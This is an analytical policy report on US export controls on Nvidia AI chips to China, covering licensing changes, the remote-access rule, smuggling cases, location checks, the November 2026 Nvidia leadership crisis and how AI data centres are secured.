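A president can also decide whether to allow a sale before the review begins. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Commerce had sent applications to export Nvidia's H200 to the other three departments for review. Trump had already announced that he would allow the sales, so a Pentagon official who objected would have been contradicting him.

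### From the A800 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original limit covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 but kept their arithmetic speed, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

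BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023 and extended the controls to many chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is much better at inference than one would expect from its score.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
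| H100 | 15,832 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025; government agreed to license sales in July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Not allowed |

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and commitments. Officials reversed course in July, after Huang lobbied Trump. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump added the condition that the government receive 15% of the revenue. This was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and at the end of the month Nvidia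 told investors that the government had still not published a rule implementing it.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share for the government. H200s bound for China must first come to the United States for independent testing, and in January 2026 he put a 25% tariff on importing them for that purpose. This time the government therefore collects its share when the chips enter the country, which is easier to defend than a tax on exports.

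The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the matching change to licensing that month. Officials previously presumed they would deny applications to export such chips, but now they judge each one on its merits. A company can ship no more than half as many H200s to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. It must also show that the exports won't take foundry capacity away from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

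### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could try to avoid export controls by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand, since the controls traditionally cover only the movement of goods and technology.

BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It regulates the rental indirectly, through the chips. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million:

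12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A few racks of Blackwell chips would exceed the licence threshold, which is equivalent to 758 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, so an operator would need a licence to host a Chinese developer's training run of that size at one site. BIS counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a training run between sites. A developer could still rent several unconnected clusters for separate experiments or for inference.

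The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips. Operators that already served them on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Companies also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Sales to US-based companies in those countries are largely exempt. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of sales to independent data centres abroad.

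The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their rules, and the Treasury isn't one of the four departments that normally review chip licences.

### Do chip makers need the Chinese market?

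Nvidia's first argument against the controls is that foreign revenue pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead. In the financial year ending in January 2025, it sold $17.1 billion of products to customers in China, including Hong Kong. That was about 13% of its revenue and more than the $12.9 billion it spent on research and development.

Nvidia's case for selling to China is much weaker now. At the rate Nvidia reported for the three months to October 2026, its data centre business takes in $17.1 billion about every two weeks. TSMC's most advanced production lines are fully booked, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China usually has another buyer. Nvidia would have a stronger case if the AI boom ended. Companies that sell chipmaking machines have a stronger case than Nvidia because China provided more than a third of the revenue of Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of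 the largest American suppliers, in their 2024 financial years.

The shortage that weakens the companies' argument also strengthens the security argument that sales to China leave fewer chips for American buyers. The H200 and Blackwell both use TSMC's 4-nanometre family of processes and scarce high-bandwidth memory. BIS can check the 50% cap by counting shipments, but checking whether foundry capacity would have gone to an American order is much harder, because that depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made.

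The cap still allows large sales. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could buy 500,000, equal to about 3% of the world's AI compute in January 2026. But stopping those sales would mostly help commercial customers in the United States, because the intelligence agencies' shortage comes largely from a lack of money and secure buildings.

### Do bans build up Huawei?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export bans push Chinese customers towards Huawei, which then has the revenue to improve its own chips. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced accelerators had fallen from 95% to zero. Early American chipmaking lends his argument some support, since large government orders for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo programme helped manufacturers cut costs, and guaranteed sales in China could do the same for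 Huawei.

Huawei's progress has been limited so far. Three years after the first controls, its share of shipments was only about 3%. Its production depends on SMIC, which has no EUV machines, and on memory chips, which are scarce. Chinese developers and universities still go to considerable trouble to get Nvidia chips, which suggests that Huawei's aren't yet a full substitute. The Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington does, so lifting the controls might slow Huawei's growth but would not end it.

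### Do American chips reach the Chinese military?

Public procurement records show that universities with military links have obtained restricted chips, according to Reuters investigations cited in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, 2026). Northwestern Polytechnical University, which the US government blacklisted in 2001 over alleged missile work, recorded a purchase of two H200s in October 2026. In January its cybersecurity school had contracted for access to two servers with eight H200s each. A July 2025 notice from the Harbin Institute of Technology, also blacklisted over missile programmes, describes a server with eight A100s.

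These records, which cover 26 GPUs in total, show that blacklisted institutions want American chips and can find intermediaries to supply them. It is unclear from the records what the chips were for, and both universities also do civilian research. Twenty-six GPUs are far too few to train a frontier model, but one eight-GPU server can run or adapt many open models. Export controls are unlikely to stop purchases this small.

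The smuggling cases involve far more chips. According to federal prosecutors, smugglers sent at least $510 million of Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. At $50,000 for each GPU and its share of the server, that would be about 10,000 GPUs. When Super Micro's auditors visited the supposed customer in Southeast Asia that August, they saw rows of dummy servers. The smugglers used a hair dryer to swap labels and serial stickers, and used the dummies again for Commerce Department inspectors.

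In an opinion article calling for an investigation of Nvidia, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian treat the case against the company as stronger than this evidence supports. A dishonest customer could have deceived Nvidia along with everyone else. But Huang had denied for years that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. He did not repeat that denial to Congress in December 2026, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*.

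The total amount of smuggling is very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 study for CNAS, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That was a substantial addition to legal sales. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s to China that year. By score, an H20 has 15% of an H100's power:

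1,000,000 × 0.15 = 150,000 H100 equivalents

If most of the smuggled chips were roughly as powerful as an H100, smugglers may have supplied nearly as much computing power as Nvidia's legal H20 sales. But 140,000 H100s would be less than 1% of the world's AI compute in January 2026. Smuggling at that rate can supply a few Chinese laboratories but could not close the gap with the United States.

### Would losing American chips slow Chinese developers?

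The Beijing start-up Moonshot released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026), Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. Opponents of export controls can point to Kimi K3 as proof that the controls don't work.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had a different explanation. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, and using others in Thailand. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, K3 is evidence of weak enforcement, but is much less useful for judging whether Chinese laboratories can manage without American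 chips. His claim that the use of chips in Thailand broke US rules is less certain. BIS takes a similar view of some earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster thinks its legal claims about them could be challenged.

Moonshot itself seems to expect serious harm from the new rule. People familiar with its plans told The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that its usual six months between major releases could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Tadepalli's formula for research progress gives a rough idea of what that implies. If progress depends on compute to the power of 0.45 and Moonshot keeps the same researchers, its speed would halve when

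(remaining compute)^0.45 = 0.5, so remaining compute ≈ 0.21

Moonshot would therefore be losing almost four-fifths of its computing power. The time between releases is a crude measure of progress, but a doubling would be hard to explain unless Moonshot relied heavily on chips abroad.

This is a forecast from unnamed people, and the company may find other suppliers or apply for licences. It will also be hard to separate the rule's effect from that of better defences against distillation. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had made distillation harder. A source said the new rule could delay the release until 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. If so, the shortage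 has led Z.AI to use its chips more efficiently, which would partly offset the controls.

### How location checks work

An inspector with a list of serial numbers can't be sure that a server is genuine, as the Super Micro case showed, whereas a location check tests the chip itself.

Nvidia's H100 and later data centre chips contain a secret key that lets each one sign messages. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond and have to go both ways:

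maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a company claims that a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, and a server across the border in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server, or 750 if the signal somehow travelled at the full speed of light. The nearest part of mainland China is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

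A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network or an indirect cable route can also cause delay. Officials would need trusted servers fairly close to the chips, especially in northern Vietnam or Thailand, where legal sites are a short distance from China. Smugglers who extracted a chip's key could have another machine in Malaysia answer in its place. They could also disconnect the chip, in which case inspectors would not know where it was but would know which customer to question.

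The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have responded to a location check. But a check would not flag a Chinese developer renting chips in Thailand, because those chips are where their owner says they are. Officials would still need the remote-access rule and honest customer records to identify who is using the chips and what model they are training.

### Nvidia's objections to built-in controls

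In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement opposing "kill switches" and backdoors in chips. He argued that any hidden way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption device that gave officials a way to read private messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Reber also warned that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. That is a commercial problem in China, where officials are already suspicious of Nvidia's chips.

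His argument is strong against a kill switch, which an enemy could use to shut down hospitals or military systems as well as smuggled servers, but weaker against a location check, which only has to show where a chip is and doesn't need to be able to turn it off. A location check would still add software that hackers could attack and would reveal where the world's data centres are, so it matters who runs the trusted servers and who can see the results.

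Nvidia has since shown that it can do something similar. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Customers could choose whether to install it, starting with Blackwell chips. Making it optional fits Reber's view that owners should control such features, but smugglers would not install it.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

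Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. Lawmakers have put three export-control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The version that a House committee approved in January 2026 also let Congress review and block sales of less powerful chips, much as it can with arms exports.
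- **The Chip Security Act**, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of becoming law.
- **The Match Act** covers the machines that make chips, and would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls as strict as those of the United States.

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the July move to add all three as a new escalation in the technology rivalry with China. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Nvidia had won a similar fight a year earlier, when negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the 2025 defence bill. The act would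 have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American buyers first.

The companies have been less successful this time. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last person whose approval the bill's supporters needed to include them. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed. Bloomberg reported that day that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days, with support from both parties, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The bill would then go to Trump for his signature.

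An 18-month ban would run until about June 2028. Trump reversed the H20 restrictions on his own, but he could not do that with this ban. By the time it ends, though, Blackwell will be more than three years old and Nvidia will probably have replaced it at least twice.

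## What did the Nvidia leadership crisis of November 2026 reveal?

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Congress was still debating new export rules that would affect Nvidia more than any other company. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after President Trump had pressed for his return and officials had informally assured the directors that it was safe.

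### Huang's resignation

On 8 November Nvidia announced that independent directors would investigate the reports about Huang. The board wrote that it had confidence in Huang and "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Two days later Nvidia named the investigators as Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

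Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, but gave no reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over while the board looked for a permanent successor, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair.

On 17 November Nvidia set up a board committee of three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson, to oversee national security and export controls. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. Nvidia's existing security and trade compliance teams will report directly to the committee, and to Kress on daily business.

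### The Megaspeed questions

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. At $50,000 for each GPU and its share of a server, $2 billion would buy about 40,000 GPUs.

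US officials suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working for Chinese intelligence, according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026). Beijing denies this. Jensen Huang has acknowledged a relationship with her, which a foreign intelligence service could have used to gain information or influence. He told House lawmakers that he never gave her confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and has no role there now. Cook could not reach her for comment and cites no publicly verifiable evidence for the officials' suspicion.

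Proof that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence would not prove that Megaspeed's chips reached China, or vice versa. Chinese developers could also have rented the chips while they stayed outside China, and US controls did little to prevent this before the remote-access rule. Nvidia could therefore have followed the export rules and still supplied computing power to Chinese developers.

The government's handling of Megaspeed is also in question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that Commerce had been slow to restrict chip exports to the company (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*). Cabinet secretaries seldom criticise each other's departments in public. His frustration may help explain the Treasury's unusual role in writing the remote-access rule.

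### How the president intervened

Nvidia's board had insisted that it was not considering Huang's return. Over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, Trump administration officials worked out how to get him reinstated and offered the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Slashdot's *Trump Is Said to Have Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, adds that Trump directed the effort and enlisted Vice President JD Vance to obtain assurances from federal officials that Huang faced no criminal charges and that they didn't consider him a security risk.

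The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), reported that the assurances came from Attorney General Todd Blanche. Trump, Vance and other officials passed them on to board members over 48 hours. The Journal calls the campaign unprecedented, which is debatable because Trump demanded in 2025 that Intel's chief executive resign.

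The people involved describe the contacts differently. Trump says the board asked him for assurance on national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*), but he has also said that he "convinced them". Huang told senators that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance offered to make officials available to the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, says Huang told House lawmakers that Vance had urged the board to reinstate him (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*). The House interview took place behind closed doors, so outsiders can't compare what Huang said there with what he told senators.

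Officials can reasonably tell directors what they know if the directors ask whether their chief executive is a security risk. But if the officials also press for a particular decision, the directors have to consider how refusing might harm a company that needs export licences from the same administration.

### Who told the board there was no risk?

The board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang. Nvidia announced that the board was confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk. The directors did not name the officials or describe what they had been told. Their own investigation, opened 15 days earlier, was still under way.

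Senators from both parties wanted to know who had given the input. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked what the finding was based on and whether the FBI had given Huang a defensive briefing, in which agents warn someone that foreign spies are targeting them. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked which officials had contributed and what they had said. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on the administration to explain. But Mascaro and Jalonick note that senior Republicans were mostly quiet, and that several of those who spoke most forcefully were about to leave Congress.

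The senators had good reason to ask, because the officials' public statements don't rule out a security risk. Blanche said Huang was not under investigation, and Vance said there was no evidence that he had committed a crime. But an innocent person can still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. Blanche oversees the FBI, which leads US efforts to catch foreign spies, so his assurances may have rested on a proper assessment, but the public has not seen one.

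The government already judges this kind of risk formally when it decides whether to grant or renew a security clearance. Officials apply written criteria, including foreign influence, and record a decision that the person can challenge. A clearance doesn't determine who may run a private company, but the process makes a particular agency responsible for the judgement. According to EconoTimes' *Huang Tells Senate He Cannot Confirm His Clearance Remains Active* (2026), Huang could not tell senators whether his clearance was still active. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and a clearance can lapse for routine reasons. If the report is right, the board relied on informal assurances while Huang was unsure of his formal status.

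### The disputed Pentagon discussion

The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Pentagon leaders discussed Huang's reinstatement and whether the threat of the Defense Production Act could be used as leverage over Nvidia's board. Those taking part included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. An unnamed administration official told the newspaper that the law could force Nvidia to move more production to military projects, which would reduce its potential profits.

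A Pentagon official told Newsweek that these conversations "never happened" and that none of the three men had made such a proposal. The newspaper's sources and the Pentagon official are all anonymous, and no public document shows which account is true.

The Act would have been a weak tool for this purpose, because Nvidia could still charge its normal price for anything the Pentagon ordered. To seriously damage profits, the Pentagon would have had to place and pay for an enormous order. A threat to use the Act might still have worried the directors, since even a short delay could upset Nvidia's biggest customers.

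### Nvidia's new compliance programmes

On 30 November, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced new measures against smuggling. The most concrete is that it will now require "neoclouds" based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US export inspectors. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

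Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data centre GPUs so far. Even if all of them were Blackwell Ultras, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they would equal about 250,000 H100s. Nvidia had probably supplied more than half of the 15 million H100 equivalents in the world by January 2026, so the software covers at most about 3% of Nvidia's installed computing power. Coverage should grow, but Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software. A location check also can't identify remote users. Nvidia says it is applying the new remote-access rule worldwide to deal with them, and it supports a law to give the rule a firmer legal basis.

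Nvidia also changed who supervises compliance. On 23 November it said a new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of the board, but a week later it said the officer would report to both the board and the chief executive. The chief security officer and a new vice president for intelligence and national security will also report to Huang. He now supervises much of the staff responsible for preventing a repeat of the problems the board is investigating. Many companies have similar arrangements, and a compliance officer can achieve little without the chief executive's support, but the new system's independence now depends heavily on Johnson's committee.

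### Huang's testimony

House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December. The senior Republicans on two House committees suggested afterwards that they were not satisfied, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used the phrase "willful blindness", which has a legal meaning. Under US export rules, a company counts as knowing that a buyer will divert its chips if it is aware of a high probability of this. Officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts.

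Two days later Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee, which had asked him and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify or face subpoenas (Pringle (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had denied for years. He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

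That statement leaves room for sales to customers whom Nvidia should have suspected but did not. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed Huang on companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers with links to the Chinese military. Huang answered that such users were not Nvidia's customers and were hard to identify. That is true, but Nvidia can investigate the company that buys the chips. Huang told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that Nvidia was still looking into companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports. Nvidia's own checks had evidently missed those connections.

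Huang still argued for selling abroad. He told Britt that older American chips should compete in foreign markets when the government permits it, a position she called "totally unacceptable". The committee's chair, Tim Scott, endorsed the defence bill's chip provisions that same day. It is unclear whether the crisis changed Scott's mind, but it can't have helped Nvidia's lobbying against the provisions.

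### Does the United States depend on Huang or on Nvidia?

Trump's officials feared for the economy as well as for the technology race with China. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) describes economic fear as one reason for the campaign for Huang's return. According to the Financial Times, influential figures in Silicon Valley had told Trump and Vance that Huang was personally essential to American progress in AI.

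Huang's absence would have made little difference to chip supplies in the short term. Nvidia had booked its supplies far ahead, and the board expected customer commitments and product plans to continue uninterrupted, so the Pentagon would have received much the same accelerators in 2027 whoever was chief executive. But eleven days are too few to judge the longer-term effect. Huang has led Nvidia for 33 years, and a successor might have made worse decisions about which chips to design or how much manufacturing capacity to book.

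Investors could have reacted much faster. Nvidia helps finance some of its customers, so a loss of confidence in the company could make AI projects elsewhere harder to fund. This dependence is real, but developing other suppliers and preparing a successor would be a safer way to reduce it than making one executive harder to remove.

### A government that promotes and polices the same company

Trump had practical reasons to help Nvidia, because the Pentagon relies on its chips and the government takes a share of its H200 sales to China. But his administration also has to decide which chips Nvidia may export and investigate how other chips reached China. Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, complained in November that Nvidia had reportedly received approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, some to companies tied to the Chinese military. Mascaro and Jalonick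 say Lutnick, whose department issues the export licences, has close ties with Nvidia.

Blanche's role is especially awkward. His prosecutors bring chip-smuggling cases, including the one over Super Micro's servers, and Nvidia says it is cooperating with continuing government investigations. If prosecutors later found evidence against Huang, they would have to pursue a man whom the attorney general had helped to clear for his return. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That may well be right, but the department's part in the campaign makes its statement less persuasive.

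The White House says its policy is consistent. Its spokesman, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies". The White House can support Huang and still enforce that policy, as long as the officials who handle licences and prosecutions can act against Nvidia without the president's approval. Trump's personal involvement makes it harder to believe that they can.

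### What remains unproven

No public evidence shows that Huang passed secrets to anyone, that Nvidia knowingly sold chips to smugglers, or that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. It is also unclear how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, went to China, and whether anyone profited from advance knowledge of Huang's return. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to investigate stock trades made before the announcement.

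Nvidia's records on the matter may provide some answers, and Scott said he would demand that the company preserve all of them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wants to subpoena board members, who could say which officials contacted them and what they promised. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Warren will chair the committee from January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Kim's investigation for the board will also continue, but Nvidia has not promised to publish his findings.

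## Who protects privately owned chips and data centres from attack and theft?

Private companies provide most of the security for American AI compute, even though US officials call it a strategic asset. The reports about Jensen Huang concerned one way a foreign intelligence service can approach a chip maker. Spies can also recruit an engineer or break into a network, and an enemy's armed forces can bomb a data centre. Companies can deal with many of these threats alone, but probably not with a determined attack by a major state.

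### What is there to steal or destroy?

Chip designers have to protect their design files and the cryptographic keys they use to sign software. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole employee credentials and confidential data from Nvidia, and criminals soon used stolen Nvidia certificates to make malicious programs look genuine. Someone who steals a chip design still needs a foundry that can make the chip. Manufacturing secrets may therefore be worth more than chip designs to China, whose leading foundry has no EUV machines.

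AI developers have to protect the weights of their models, which a thief could run immediately. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and copying them unnoticed is hard. Research ideas are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Better algorithms account for much of the recent progress in AI, so these ideas may be as valuable as the weights.

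Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of doing this on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The developers allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and middlemen to avoid detection. Physical security at the data centre does not prevent this, because the model sends out its answers in normal use.

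An attacker who only wants to stop the computing can attack the power supply or the cooling, since a rack of AI accelerators soon overheats if its coolant pumps stop. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that the control systems for such equipment matter more when the attacker is a state. It also finds that existing data centre standards rarely deal adequately with the faint signals that electronics leak, except at classified sites.

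### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of AI security uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, with five security levels defined by the attackers each should stop. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), for which RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The top-level examples below come from a later RAND design, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026).

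| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on central servers only, guarded buildings, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Access to weights only through restricted software, checks for insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
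| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | One-way data links, fixed software, very limited physical access |

The hardware limit at SL4 shows how a simple measure can frustrate even a skilled thief. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits:

At 1 gigabit a second: 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

At 1 megabit a second: 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days

The slower connection can still carry about 20,000 words a second, enough to send text to many users. But a company would need a faster one to send video or move the model between sites.

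A company can reach the lower levels with good commercial security. SL3 is harder because the company has to restrict its own researchers, and the experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a major risk. They disagreed much more about what the most capable states can do, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain.

RAND argues that companies could already use proven technology to build SL5 data centres for running finished models. It recommends them for national security and emergency services, but accepts that their fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for most other uses. They would suit an intelligence agency better than a laboratory that changes its code every day. RAND still wants detailed designs and prototypes, so nobody yet knows how well the idea works at full scale.

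Companies cannot provide some kinds of protection themselves. The government knows which firms foreign spies are targeting, and it has intelligence files on some of the people who apply for jobs at those firms. US law also generally bars private companies from shooting down or jamming drones. RAND's security levels cover only theft, so a data centre could meet SL5 and still be destroyed in an air attack.

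### What Trump ordered in section 4(c)

In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. He gave them 120 days, until 3 October 2026, and required them to work through the AI Security Center, a unit the NSA set up in 2023.

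The White House text lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may" include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and computer security at data centres
- technical support like that for defence contractors

The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the scheme as voluntary. Section 4(c) sets no minimum standard of security and does not require companies to report breaches. Chip makers could presumably take part, because Trump's definition of AI technology includes chips, though the section doesn't name them.

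Help with vetting could be especially useful. Nextgov reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. But it could also be unfair. An engineer who loses a security clearance can challenge the decision, whereas a job applicant might never learn that they were rejected because of a secret warning. Trump did not say in the memorandum how officials should prevent this.

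### What existed by December 2026?

According to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the NSA said on 8 December that it was working with AI laboratories on a collective defence. It said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The agency did not name the laboratories, and the public could see little of what the two sides had agreed. The quoted statement contained nothing about chip designs or the physical protection of data centres.

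Some of this work is older than Trump's order. The Washington Times (2024) reported in September 2024 that the NSA was forming a small number of partnerships with key AI companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with developers and said the agency wanted access to "all the models". That access partly concerns a separate voluntary scheme, in which developers can let the government test some models for up to 30 days before wider release.

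The NSA's AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, probably following Trump's attempt to rebrand AI, which Croxton (2026) describes in *'Super Intelligence'*. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* invites companies to work with the centre but names no partners. It also describes the centre as part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose future was unclear when the NSA began a major reorganisation in September (Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*).

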